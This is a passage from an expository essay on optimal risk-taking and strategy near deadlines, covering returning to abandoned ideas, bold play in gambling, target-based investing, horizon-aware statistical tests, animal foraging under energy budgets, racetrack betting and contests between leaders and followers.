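Carnehl and Schneider suggest a more distinctive test using academic researchers who must earn a permanent post within a fixed number of years. Among those who succeed, researchers with a moderate amount of time might take longer on average than those with less or more. When time is short, slow researchers drop out, leaving only the quick successes. Researchers with a lot of time start by trying to publish the work they already have, and some succeed quickly. Those in between start with new projects. The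 prediction holds only if finding and finishing new projects is fast enough, so anyone testing it would first need to measure those speeds.

### Which assumptions matter

The person returns to the old idea only if there is a deadline and a new idea takes time to convert into a solution. Suppose instead that an alternative solves the problem as soon as the person finds it. In the numerical case, search would then produce solutions at a rate of 1, compared with an expected 0.56 for the direct attempt. This comparison would not change as the deadline approached, so the person should search until the last moment. If the old idea were more promising, they might begin with a direct attempt, but they would never return to it after giving it up.

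Without a deadline, the person would switch at most once, from the direct attempt to searching. But with any fixed deadline, however distant, the best plan ends with a direct attempt. In the numerical case, that final attempt always takes at least 0.92 units of time, although with a very distant deadline the person is almost certain to find an alternative before the attempt begins.

Without the penalty for effort, the person still makes a last direct attempt. But if the two routes would be equally valuable without a deadline, the person has no reason to begin with a direct attempt, because leaving all the direct work until after the search would give at least as good a chance of success.

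If conversion is slow, the best plan can have four stages. Carnehl and Schneider give an example in which λ = 1, p = 0.8 and conversion has a hazard rate of only 0.5. A direct solution is worth 9, while a solution from the alternative is worth 10.25 and has no conversion cost. With a long enough deadline, the person starts by searching for the more valuable solution. As the chance of converting an alternative in time falls, the person switches to the direct attempt. If that fails for long enough, the person becomes so pessimistic about the old idea that a second search is worthwhile, followed by a last direct attempt.

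The result that search happens in a single block is therefore less general than the result that the last attempt is direct. Near the deadline, the value of finding an alternative shrinks to zero while a direct attempt still has some chance of success, so the direct attempt is better no matter how the person spent the earlier time.

Doing nothing may still be better than a last direct attempt. Carnehl and Schneider assume a prize large enough to keep the person working until the deadline. In the last moments, the direct attempt is worthwhile only if λpB is at least the cost c. With λ = 3/4, c = 1/2 and a belief p that has fallen to 0.2, the prize B must be at least about 3.3. A person with less to gain should give up before the deadline, even though a late success is still possible.

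The alternative may also be flawed. Carnehl and Schneider consider a person who finds a second doubtful idea and can freely return to the first. The person should work on the new idea until failures make it look no more promising than the old one, then divide their effort equally between the two. In the case they analyse, where the first idea is moderately promising, the person still searches in one block and still ends with a direct attempt if the search finds nothing.

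### Returning to old ideas without a deadline

Even without a deadline, people can have good reason to return to an abandoned idea. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies a solver who can think of as many approaches as they like, at a fixed cost for each. Every approach has the same initial chance of being valid, and work on a valid one eventually produces a solution. The solver has no deadline but wants to succeed soon because later rewards count for less.

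If the solver knows how hard the problem is, they should spend the same amount of time on each approach and never return to one they have abandoned. Failure on one approach provides no information about the others, so an abandoned approach looks no better later than when the solver left it.

The best plan changes when the solver does not know how hard the problem is. A valid approach produces solutions faster on an easy problem than on a hard one, so a lack of success could mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem needs more work. If a second approach also fails, the problem is more likely to be hard, so the solver has reason to be less discouraged by the first failure.

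In Wu's numerical example, each approach has a 75 percent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard. The solver should work on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then divide their effort between the two until 2.25 before thinking of a third.

Bayes' rule explains the return. The table gives the solver's beliefs after each of the first two periods of unsuccessful work.

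| | After failing on the first approach | After failing on both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the problem is hard | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Probability that the first approach is valid | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Expected success rate on the first approach | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Initial expected success rate on a new approach | 1.05 | 0.98 |

The first approach is now more likely to be valid, but the solver expects a valid approach to take longer. These effects almost cancel out, and the expected success rate on the first approach falls very slightly. A new approach loses more of its appeal because the solver still has to do the work of thinking of it and now expects slower results. The solver therefore spends a little longer on the old approaches before looking for a new one.

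Wu proves that this pattern continues. Each time the solver thinks of another approach, they should work longer on every approach before looking for the next. If even a hard problem has a solution, they should never permanently stop looking for new approaches. After enough failure, they conclude that all their approaches are probably flawed. Work on flawed approaches reveals nothing about the problem's difficulty, so the solver's estimate of that difficulty moves back toward what it was at the start, when looking for a new approach was worthwhile.

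Someone who returns to an old idea is therefore not necessarily under time pressure. Wu notes that the deadline causes the return in Carnehl and Schneider's model, while in Wu's model the cause is what the solver has learned. In practice both causes could apply, since a person with a deadline may also be unsure how hard the problem is.

People's behavior before and after they return to the old idea can help distinguish the two explanations. In Carnehl and Schneider's main model, people return because they have failed to find an alternative, and they then stay with the old idea until the deadline. In Wu's model, they return after finding an alternative and failing to make it work, and they later look for another.

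An experimenter could learn more by moving the deadline. In Carnehl and Schneider's numerical example, people should return to the old idea when 1.2 units of time remain, whether the deadline is 1.9 or 4. They would therefore return after 0.7 units with the earlier deadline and after 2.8 with the later one. If the return depends only on what people have learned about the problem, a later deadline should not delay the return.

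## Gambling to reach a target before time runs out

When only reaching a target counts, a person can be right to turn down a safe gain for a gamble, even if the gamble is worse on average and they would learn nothing from it. The chemist who returned to a doubtful method, by contrast, gave up no safe gain.

Suppose a player wins a prize for reaching a certain score and gets nothing for falling short. A safe move adds 1 point. A risky move adds 3 points with probability 1/4 and otherwise adds nothing. The player knows these odds, so exploration has no value. The risky move adds only 0.75 points on average, so someone paid by the point should never choose it.

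If the player is three points short with three moves left, three safe moves are certain to win the prize. Gambling first would cut the chance to 58 percent, even with the best possible play afterwards. If the player is three points short with two moves left, safe play would end one point short, so the player should gamble, and gamble again if the first attempt fails. This strategy wins with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16. With one move left, a gamble wins with probability 1/4.

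Backward induction gives the best chance from each position.

| Points short | 1 move left | 2 moves left | 3 moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 44% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 30% |
| 6 | 0% | 6% | 16% |

The player ends with either the prize or nothing, as in Carnehl and Schneider's model when effort is free, so the player's taste for risk doesn't affect the choice. A player who stays on pace for the target plays safe even as the deadline approaches. Falling behind is what forces a gamble, as when the player is four points short with three moves left.

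### Bold play when the odds are bad

In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a casino gambler with the same aim. The gambler wants to turn a small sum into a larger target sum, can stake any part of their money, and faces odds that favour the house. Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

A gambler with $250 needs $1,000 and bets on red at an American roulette wheel. Red wins 18 times in 38 and pays an amount equal to the stake. A bold gambler stakes all $250 and, if that wins, all $500. The chance of winning both bets is 22.4 percent. A gambler who stakes $10 at a time until reaching $1,000 or going broke succeeds about 0.03 percent of the time.

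Small stakes do so badly because the casino takes an average of 5.3 cents from every dollar staked. The bold gambler stakes $487 on average and expects to lose about $26. The cautious one stakes the same dollars repeatedly, about $4,740 in total, and expects to lose nearly all of the original $250.

None of this requires a deadline. A limit on the number of spins lowers the bold gambler's chance of success but may leave the stakes unchanged. With $375, bold play reaches $1,000 about 34 percent of the time if the gambler has three spins, 22 percent with two, and never with one. Yao (2007) proved in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* that bold play remains the best policy under a time limit if the bet wins at most half the time and pays no more than the stake. Red at roulette meets both conditions, but a bet on a single number fails the second because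 it pays 35 times the stake. Yao also showed that bold play under a time limit is not always optimal when these conditions aren't met.

Pestien and Sudderth (1985) proved in *Continuous-Time Red and Black* that, in a game played continuously with no time limit, a player trying to reach a target should make μ/σ² as large as possible. Here μ is the average rate at which the player's position changes, and σ is the size of its random fluctuations. Doubling the stake doubles both μ and σ, which halves μ/σ². In an unfavourable game μ is negative, so halving the ratio brings it closer to zero and the largest stake is best. In a favourable game μ is positive, so the player should keep the stakes small.

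With a time limit, the player also needs to move fast enough. Sudderth and Weerasinghe (1989) showed in *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* that if one choice maximises both σ and μ/σ², that choice is best. In an unfavourable game the largest stake maximises both, so bold play is still right. In a favourable game the two aims conflict, because a larger stake raises σ but lowers μ/σ². The player then has to weigh the safety of small stakes against the risk of running out of time.

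### Favourable bets with a time limit

A player has $50, needs $100, and can bet any part of their money at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. With unlimited tosses, very small bets on heads would make reaching $100 almost certain, but with only one toss left, the player has to bet all $50 and has a 60 percent chance of success.

With three tosses left, the best first stake is $25. If the first toss is heads, the player has $75 and stakes another $25, which leaves either $100 or $50. If it is tails, the player has $25 and stakes all of it on the second toss. A player with $50 and one toss left stakes all of it. This plan reaches $100 whenever at least two of the three tosses are heads, which happens 64.8 percent of the time.

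The same method works for any odd number of tosses. The player chooses stakes that lead to $100 if and only if most of the tosses land heads.

| Tosses left | Best stake as a share of wealth | Chance of doubling the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 65% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 99 | 8% | 98% |

The Kelly bet is the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For this coin it is 20 percent of wealth, whatever the target or the number of tosses. A player with 99 tosses should stake less than that because they have time to spare. With nine tosses, Kelly betting would usually be too slow to reach the target in time, so the player should stake more.

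Martin Kulldorff analysed favourable games with a time limit in 1993, and Sid Browne gave a formula for investors in 1999. In Browne's problem, an investor can hold cash or a risky asset and wants the best chance of reaching a target by a fixed date. If cash earns no interest, the amount to hold in the risky asset is

b · φ(Φ⁻¹(x/b)) / (σ√τ).

Here x is current wealth, b is the target, τ is the time left in years, and σ is the asset's volatility, the standard deviation of its annual return. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the z for which Φ(z) = p. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal bell curve at z, which is 0.399 at the centre.

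The formula comes from treating the plan as buying a claim that pays b if the asset ends above a certain price and nothing otherwise. The investor picks that price so that the claim costs x. At zero interest the claim's value is bΦ(d), where d measures how far the asset is above the required price, in units of its typical movement over the remaining time. Setting this value equal to x gives d = Φ⁻¹(x/b). A 1 percent rise in the asset increases d by 0.01/(σ√τ), and multiplying this by bφ(d) gives the change in the claim's value. The investor matches these changes by holding the amount of the asset given by the formula and adjusting it continuously.

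When the investor's wealth is half the target, x/b is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero. With σ = 0.2 and a year left, the holding is 0.399b/0.2, or about 2b, which is four times the investor's wealth. With three months left, √τ is 0.5, so the holding doubles to eight times wealth. The table gives the holding for other positions, and the chance of success for an asset whose average return is 8 percent a year.

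| Share of target already held | Holding ÷ wealth, 1 year left | Holding ÷ wealth, 3 months left | Success, 1 year left | Success, 3 months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8 | 17.5 | 19% | 14% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 66% | 58% |
| 90% | 0.98 | 1.95 | 95% | 93% |

The Kelly holding for this asset would always be twice the investor's wealth. An investor who has 90 percent of the target should hold less than that, and one who has 50 percent should hold far more.

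The average return affects the chance of success but does not appear in the formula for the holding, so an investor who expects 8 percent a year should hold the same amount as one who expects 2 percent. With little time left, the average return hardly matters, and the chance of success approaches x/b, as in a fair game.

These chances depend on unlimited borrowing. An investor who holds eight times their wealth in the asset has to borrow seven times their wealth, and a sudden 12.5 percent fall in the asset would wipe them out. This can't happen under the formula's assumptions that prices never jump and that the investor can adjust the holding at every instant without cost. An investor who could not borrow and kept everything in the asset would have about one chance in 700 of doubling their money within the year, compared with 66 percent under Browne's plan.

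Heavy borrowing also appears in the related problem of making money last until death, which comes at an unknown date. *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin under Borrowing Constraints* describes an earlier finding that a person who spends a constant amount and has almost nothing left should borrow heavily to invest. The paper calls this unappealing and works out what to do if the person cannot borrow at all.

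### Statistical tests with a limited sample

A researcher who can collect only a fixed number of observations faces almost the same problem as the coin player. In a method called testing by betting, the researcher imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis, for example that a coin is fair. If the hypothesis is true, the odds are fair, so the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler reaches $20, the researcher rejects the hypothesis. The usual advice is the Kelly bet, which suits a researcher who can keep collecting data indefinitely. But if the researcher can collect only N observations, the gambler has to reach $20 by the Nth.

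*Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) compares the growth the gambler still needs per observation with the average growth from Kelly bets. Its theorem covers a gambler who is roughly on schedule, with a suitable margin. If T observations remain, Kelly betting gives this gambler a probability of at least 1 − 1/T of reaching the target, while any plan that spends a large enough share of the time far from the Kelly bet succeeds at most half the time.

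The theorem applies only to very long tests. The example of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time assumes 50,000 tosses are left. With 100 tosses left, the guarantee would require a margin about five times larger than the total growth expected from Kelly bets.

Two further propositions give conditions under which a gambler who has fallen behind should stake more than the Kelly bet, and one who is ahead should stake less. For the first case, Taga and colleagues consider a gambler who has $1 and needs $20 within 20 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The Kelly bet multiplies wealth by 1.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails, and it reaches $20 only 0.086 percent of the time. A much larger bet multiplies wealth by 1.75 after heads and 0.25 after tails. Six heads in a row are then enough, and the chance of success is 13 percent.

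In their example of a gambler who is ahead, each observation is a success 99 percent of the time, five observations remain, and wealth has to grow about 55-fold. The Kelly bet multiplies wealth by about 5 after a success but leaves just over 1 percent of it after a failure. Three successes in a row reach the target, but a single failure before then puts it out of reach, so the chance of reaching it is 97.0 percent. A bet three-quarters as large also needs three successes in a row, but it leaves 26 percent of wealth after a failure. The gambler can then still reach the target with four successes in total, which raises the chance to 99.9 percent.

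Taga and colleagues also used backward induction to map the best bets in tests with 100 observations, where the only choices were half the Kelly bet, the full Kelly bet and the largest possible bet. The full Kelly bet was best in a band around the schedule, the half Kelly bet was best above that band, and the largest bet was best below it. When the hypothesis was closer to the truth, and so harder to reject, the region where the largest bet was best grew. In the hardest case, the half Kelly bet was never the best choice.

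In practice the researcher doesn't know the true average, so can't know the exact schedule. Taga and colleagues trained a computer program on more than 500,000 simulated tests, rewarding it only when it reached the target in time. They applied it without further training to six sets of real measurements, three of DNA methylation and three of relative humidity, with 100 observations per test and 5,000 repetitions. The program rejected the false hypothesis most often in five of the six sets and came very close to the best method in the sixth.

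Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, proved that when the researcher has one specific alternative in mind, the largest chance of success any betting plan can have is that of the standard test that waits for all N observations. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson described that test in 1933. It ranks the possible sets of results by how much more likely they are under the alternative than under the null hypothesis, and rejects the null for as many of the top ones as the 5 percent limit allows.

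With 20 tosses of the coin left, this test rejects after 15 or more heads and after about four-fifths of the sequences with exactly 14. A gambler who adjusts every bet to reach $20 on exactly these sequences succeeds 22 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for one large, constant bet.

For normally distributed data, Clerico and colleagues find that the best bets depend on the direction of the effect the researcher expects but not on its size. Browne's investor likewise needed to know only whether the asset's average return was positive. The two problems have the same solution. The investor's chance of success equals the standard test's chance of detecting a real effect if x/b replaces the test's 5 percent limit.

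The best test for normal data also never rejects early, because the remaining observations could reverse any lead, however large. This doesn't matter to a researcher who cares only about the deadline, but one who would also like to stop early should accept a slightly lower chance of rejecting by the deadline.

Clerico and colleagues compared several methods on coins, including a simple rule modelled on one that Taga and colleagues had used as a baseline. The rule makes the largest bet more and more often as the deadline approaches, whether the gambler is ahead or behind. It usually did worse than an earlier method, STaR-Bets, which recalculates its bets from the distance to the target and the time left. The comparison did not include the trained program, but it suggests that basing bets only on the time left works less well than also considering the distance to the target.

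### When someone else bears the loss

The gamblers described so far risk their own money. A company's owners can often leave part of a loss to its lenders, because limited liability caps the owners' losses at what they have invested. If the company is about to fail, the owners may benefit from a gamble that is expected to hurt others more than it helps them. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and often apply the phrase to insolvent banks.

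Suppose a company has assets worth 90 and must repay 100 in a year. If it keeps the assets safe, the lenders receive 90 and the owners nothing. A risky project would make the assets worth 150 with probability 0.2 and 30 with probability 0.8, an average of 54. The owners would keep 50 if it succeeded, so the project is worth 10 to them on average. The lenders' expected repayment would fall from 90 to 44.

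With more time, the owners may no longer want to gamble. If the assets safely grew by 6 a year while the debt stayed at 100, the assets would be worth 114 after four years and the owners would keep 14. They would prefer to wait if the project's two possible outcomes were unchanged at that later date. With two years left, safe growth would leave the owners only 2, and they would still prefer to gamble.

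A player in the points game who wins a fixed prize gains nothing from overshooting the target and should choose the gamble most likely to reach it. Owners keep everything above 100, so they may instead prefer a smaller chance of a much larger gain.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives an example without any debt. An agent can take a sure payoff of 1 or flip a coin to gain or lose 10. The flip is worth zero on average, so the sure payoff is better. But if the agent expects not to have to cover the loss, the flip is worth 5 and is the better choice. Choosing it would look irrational to an observer who counted the full loss.

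Limited liability does not make every bad gamble attractive. If the company's assets had been worth 110, the owners would have had 10 of their own to lose, and a bet that lost 5 with probability 0.6 and gained 5 with probability 0.4 would have cost them 1 on average. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) proves more generally, under mild assumptions, that people who are unsure how much they will have should refuse any bet with a negative average payoff once its stakes are small enough, provided they have some chance of ending above the level at which their losses stop.

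Someone certain to end at or below that level has nothing to lose from any gamble, but a small bet is not much use to them. At 90, a gain of 5 would still leave the company unable to repay its debt, so only a gamble that can win more than 10 helps the owners.

Economists have studied this incentive for decades. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) lists two papers by Golbe, from 1981 and 1988, on how approaching bankruptcy affects the risks that firms and their stockholders take. Owners may not always act on the incentive, because lenders can restrict what a company does with its assets and managers may care about their reputations after it fails.

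### Animals that need food by nightfall

A small bird in winter may have to eat a certain amount before dark to survive the night. Suppose it needs 100 seeds and can feed at a steady place or a variable one, both of which give the same amount on average. Its total by dusk would have a standard deviation of 10 seeds at the steady place and 20 at the variable one.

If the total is normally distributed, the bird's chance of survival depends on how many standard deviations separate its expected total from 100.

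| Expected total by dusk | Survival at the steady place | Survival at the variable place |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Nearly 100% | 99.4% |
| 110 | 84% | 69% |
| 90 | 16% | 31% |
| 50 | Nearly 0% | 0.6% |

The bird should choose the steady place when it expects to get enough, and the variable one when it does not. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule. David Stephens formalised it in 1981, shortly after Thomas Caraco and colleagues published the first supporting experiment. As *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts, Caraco's team offered yellow-eyed juncos, a North American songbird, one feeder with a constant number of seeds and another with a varying number but the same average. Juncos with a high energy intake preferred the constant feeder, and those with a low intake preferred the varying one.

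Later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce this switch. According to *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*, the many tests of the rule give it only weak support, and the paper looks for other causes of the differences in risk preference between individual birds.

Some results contradict the rule. *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* gave mice a choice between a safe lever and a risky one that delivered the same amount of sugar solution on average. Well-fed mice chose both about equally. Mice deprived of food or water clearly preferred the safe lever, although the rule predicts that they would take more risk.

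In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats foraged in steady and variable patches with either short or long journeys between them. The rats spent less time in the variable patches when journeys were short, and food per hour was therefore plentiful, but treated both kinds alike when journeys were long. This change is in the predicted direction, but the rats never preferred the variable patches.

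These failures count more against the claim that animals follow the rule than against the mathematics behind it. The mice may have been hungry but able to survive without gambling, in which case the rule gives them no reason to gamble. The researchers who ran the mouse experiment treat their result as a refutation only if deprivation counts as a negative energy budget. The rule also assumes that an animal already knows how variable each food source is, but the animal has to learn this.

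The rule also makes little difference in many situations. The choice of feeding place changes the bird's chance of survival by 15 percentage points when it expects 90 or 110 seeds, but by less than one point when it expects 50 or 150. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a similar reformulation by Lim and colleagues, in which animals with very low or very high energy budgets should be nearly indifferent. Researchers who starve their animals too severely could therefore miss an effect that exists at moderate hunger.

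Animals also rarely choose the same option every time, as *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions*, a study of rufous hummingbirds, points out. The simple rule predicts that they should. But an animal trying to reach a target can have good reason to mix its choices. Suppose a bird needs seven seeds and has time for two visits. One feeder always gives three seeds, and the other gives none or six with equal probability. Two visits to the constant feeder fall one seed short, and two to the variable feeder succeed a quarter of the time. One visit to each succeeds half the time.

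Whether an animal should switch during the day depends on how its final condition affects survival. McNamara (1983), in *Optimal Control of the Diffusion Coefficient of a Simple Diffusion Process*, worked out when one particular plan of switching between the lowest and highest available variability is best over a fixed period. Under such a plan, the bird would take the variable food while behind and the steady food once ahead. Comparing hungry animals with well-fed ones tests this indirectly. A more direct test would keep an animal's shortfall the same and vary the time left before dark.

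Bateson (2002) reviews work on hummingbirds and starlings and argues that explaining foraging choices requires understanding both how they affect survival and how animals decide. An animal may have evolved habits that work well for most of its life and follow them even on the rare evening when a gamble would be better.

### The last race of the day

People at a racetrack don't need to win to survive, but many would like to go home without a loss. Suppose a bettor is $50 down before the last race and has $10 left to stake. Backing the favourite at even odds could win only $10, while backing a horse at 5 to 1 could win the full $50. If bettors aim to break even, they should prefer longer odds in the last race.

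William McGlothlin reported in 1956 that American bettors favoured long shots more strongly at the end of the day. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later cited the finding in support of their prospect theory, which holds that people judge risks by gains and losses from a reference point instead of by total wealth. But Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers, using a far larger set of American races, found that bettors in more recent data overvalued long shots throughout the day, with no sign of a stronger effect in the last race.

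Even the original finding would not show that bettors were pursuing a target, because prospect theory could also explain it. In that theory, each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Going from a $50 loss to a $60 loss therefore adds little pain compared with the relief of getting back to zero, so a person who is already behind may accept a bet they would otherwise refuse.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, makes no difference to the bettor's 5-to-1 bet, although people often use it to explain this behaviour. The day ends either in a loss or at zero, and the extra weight applies equally to the $50 and the $60 loss, so only the diminishing pain of further losses matters. Loss aversion does discourage the bettor from aiming beyond the break-even point. A 10-to-1 bet could leave the bettor $50 ahead, but that gain counts for less than the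 $50 loss it replaces.

The two explanations differ most clearly in how bad a bet the person will accept. At 5 to 1, a fair bet would win 16.7 percent of the time. Someone who cares only about breaking even should take the bet at any chance above zero. If the pain of further losses diminishes as quickly as Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, and the bettor doesn't distort the probabilities, he should accept only if the horse has at least a 14.8 percent chance. Racetracks often keep more of the stakes than the small gap between 14.8 and 16.7 percent allows, so the diminishing pain of losses alone would rarely make the last bet attractive. In prospect theory, people also exaggerate small probabilities, which could make up the difference, but that should make long shots more appealing in every race.

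A limit on the number of bets can change how a gambler plays even if they have no target. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) analyses a casino gambler who follows prospect theory and can play only a limited number of rounds. The best plan for an endless game, cut off at the last round, is usually not the best plan for the limited game.

Betting odds are a weak test of both explanations because they combine the bets of people who are ahead and people who are behind. An experiment could separate the explanations by paying a bonus for reaching a set total in a game where nobody can lose money. A person just short of the bonus with one choice left should gamble if they are pursuing the target, even though they have no loss to recover. If the experimenter then moved the bonus to a total the person had already passed, that reason to gamble would disappear, even though the person's earnings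 and number of remaining choices were unchanged.

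## Taking risks when behind a rival

In a contest, the score to beat can change, and the rival can respond to whatever the trailing side does. A hockey team that is a goal down needs one goal to draw level, but only if the other team doesn't score again. By contrast, a bettor who is $50 down before the last race knows exactly how much they need to win to break even.

Only the final gap between the two sides matters, so the trailing side gains from anything that makes the gap more variable, even if its average progress slows somewhat. A gambler who needs to reach a fixed target is in a similar position. But the trailing side has an option the gambler lacks, because it can also make the gap more variable by doing something different from the leader.

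Suppose two labs are racing for a patent. One is 2 units ahead, and each lab's progress in the remaining time has a standard deviation of 2. If both use the same method and it works equally well for both, the gap stays at 2 and the trailing lab loses. If the trailing lab uses a method whose results are unrelated to the leader's, the difference between their progress has a standard deviation of 2.83, and the trailing lab wins 24 percent of the time. Even if this method yields half a unit less on average, the trailing lab wins 19 percent of the time.

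Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, finds that the side behind will choose a less promising path for this reason, so the leader pulls further ahead on average. In the patent race, the expected gap grows from 2 to 2.5. A leader who can see the change and copy it protects the lead, as a yacht skipper does by turning whenever the boat behind turns.

The leader usually wants the gap to vary less. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, study two players who can change how much the gap between them varies but not its average movement. Each player continuously earns an amount that rises with their lead but has an upper and a lower limit. Someone far ahead is near the upper limit, so a bigger lead adds little, while losing the lead would greatly reduce their earnings. Someone far behind is near the lower limit, so they have little left to lose.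 Patient players therefore play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players choose risk.

### Working backward from the final score

A timed game adds a deadline to this problem. In *Thresholded Rewards*, McMillen and Veloso (2007) wanted a team of soccer-playing robots to choose its tactics based on the score and the time left. They valued a win at 1, a tie at 0 and a loss at −1, whatever the margin, and used backward induction to find the best choice for every score at every moment.

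In their example, the team chooses one of three plays at each step. The balanced play gives each side a 5 percent chance of scoring. The offensive play gives the team a 25 percent chance and the opponents 50 percent. The defensive play gives the team 1 percent and the opponents 2 percent. Always choosing the balanced play gives the best average goal difference.

With one step left, the expected results are as follows.

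| Play | One goal behind | Level | One goal ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | −0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Offensive | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Defensive | −0.99 | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The team does best to attack when it is behind, defend when it is ahead and play the balanced game when the scores are level. With two steps left and the scores level, the balanced play has a 0.05 chance of putting the team ahead and the same chance of putting it behind. Being ahead is then worth 0.98, because the team can defend, while being behind loses only 0.75, because it can attack. The level position is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.98 − 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.01. This small edge over its opponents comes from the team's ability to change plays, since none of the three plays gives it an edge on its own.

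This small advantage adds up over a long game. With 120 steps, a team that always chooses the balanced play wins 44.2 percent of the time and loses equally often. A team that follows the best policy wins about 50 percent of the time and loses 35 percent. It should keep to the balanced play while the score is close and plenty of time remains. As time runs out, attacking becomes worthwhile at smaller and smaller deficits.

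McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 games in which the opponents were more likely to score than the team, whichever play it chose. Maximising the average goal difference gave an average result of −0.07, while the best policy gave 0.20. But the opponents in these games never changed tactics, whereas a real opponent would start defending once it was ahead.

In *Last Minute Panic in Zero Sum Games*, Ankirchner, Blanchet-Scalliet and Kümmel (2019) let both teams respond. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither team could do better by changing its own. In their numerical examples, a team should attack more as soon as it falls behind, even if this helps its opponents score more than it helps the team itself. The leading team should defend more, and both teams should take these strategies to extremes near the end.

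The two changes can cancel out. In some examples, both teams play very differently after a goal, yet each is exactly as likely to score as before. A researcher would have to observe the teams' tactics, not just count goals, to detect that the score had changed how they played.

### When the follower gambles and when the leader does

Contestants can also face a last chance when there is no deadline. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two contestants competing for a prize P, each of whom pays a cost c per unit of time to stay in. The leader wins at hazard rate λ, and the follower cannot win without first catching up. Either contestant can drop out at any time but cannot return.

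A contestant who stays in can make a safe move or a risky one. The safe move advances them by 1 per unit of time. The risky move advances them by 1 + π on average, with random variation of size σ, and π can be negative. Both contestants see the gap and discount later payoffs at rate r.

A follower who plays safe against a leader who also plays safe will never close the gap. They would be spending resources on a contest they cannot win, so they should drop out at once. A follower who is right to stay must therefore be making the risky move, however little progress it brings on average.

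Let V(x) be the expected payoff of a contestant whose lead is x, which is negative for the follower. Taking the risky move is worthwhile when

πV′(x) + ½σ²V″(x) ≥ 0.

The first term is the value of the extra average progress, which is a loss if π is negative. The second is the value of the extra variability, which is positive for the follower because dropping out limits the damage from a bad result, while a good result could put them in front. It is negative for the leader, who has more to lose from a setback than to gain from a bigger lead.

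When the leader plays safe, the expression for the follower equals c + (r + λ)V, the cost of staying in plus a return on the value of the follower's position. Both terms are positive for any follower who should stay in, so the value of variability always outweighs the lost progress.

As an example, let P = 10, c = 1, λ = 0.4, r = 0.1 and σ = 1, with time in years. A contestant whose rival has dropped out expects (λP − c)/(r + λ) = 6. When the two are level and the risky move is as good on average as the safe one, each expects 2.45. The table, calculated from Liu's equations, shows how the risky move's average progress affects both contestants.

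| Average progress per year from the risky move | When the leader takes it | Gap at which the follower drops out |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Never | 0.81 |
| 0 | Never | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | Never | 1.22 |
| 1 (same as the safe move) | Never | 1.44 |
| 1.2 | When at least 0.94 ahead | 1.85 |
| 1.4 | Always | 2.03 |

In the first row, the risky move sets the follower back by 1 a year on average while the leader advances by 1. The follower still takes it until the gap reaches 0.81, then gives up. When the risky move is poor, the follower gives up sooner but never plays safe.

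Liu divides the cases into three. The return to risk is low if π is zero or negative, and then only the follower gambles. It is high if

π/σ ≥ ½√(r + λ) × f(λP/c),

where f rises from 0 to 1 as the contest becomes more profitable. In the example, that means a π of at least 0.32. Both contestants then take the risky move at all times because the extra progress justifies the variability even for the leader.

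Between these limits, the leader plays safe when the lead is small but makes the risky move when the follower is close to dropping out. With an average of 1.2, the leader takes the risk when the gap is between 0.94 and 1.85. A little more progress would then win the leader the contest, and the lead is big enough that one bad result is unlikely to let the follower catch up. Liu calls this a preemptive motive. The leader is trying to finish off the rival, though an observer who saw both contestants gambling might think both were desperate.

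Because the leader's hazard rate is constant, the contest is equally likely to end in the next month whether it has lasted one year or five. Both contestants' choices therefore depend only on the gap between them. In the fourth row of the table, a follower who is 1.4 behind is taking a last chance, because they would drop out if the gap were slightly larger. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, by contrast, the person returns to the old idea because of the date.

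Liu has shown that these equilibria are unique only among those that satisfy a standard set of equations, and other kinds may exist.

### Giving up instead

Many contestants who fall behind work less hard or stop altogether instead of gambling. *To Fight or to Give Up?* analyses a contest with a fixed deadline in which performance depends on effort and luck, and the players can choose only their effort. Effort is high while the players are level and collapses soon after one of them takes the lead.

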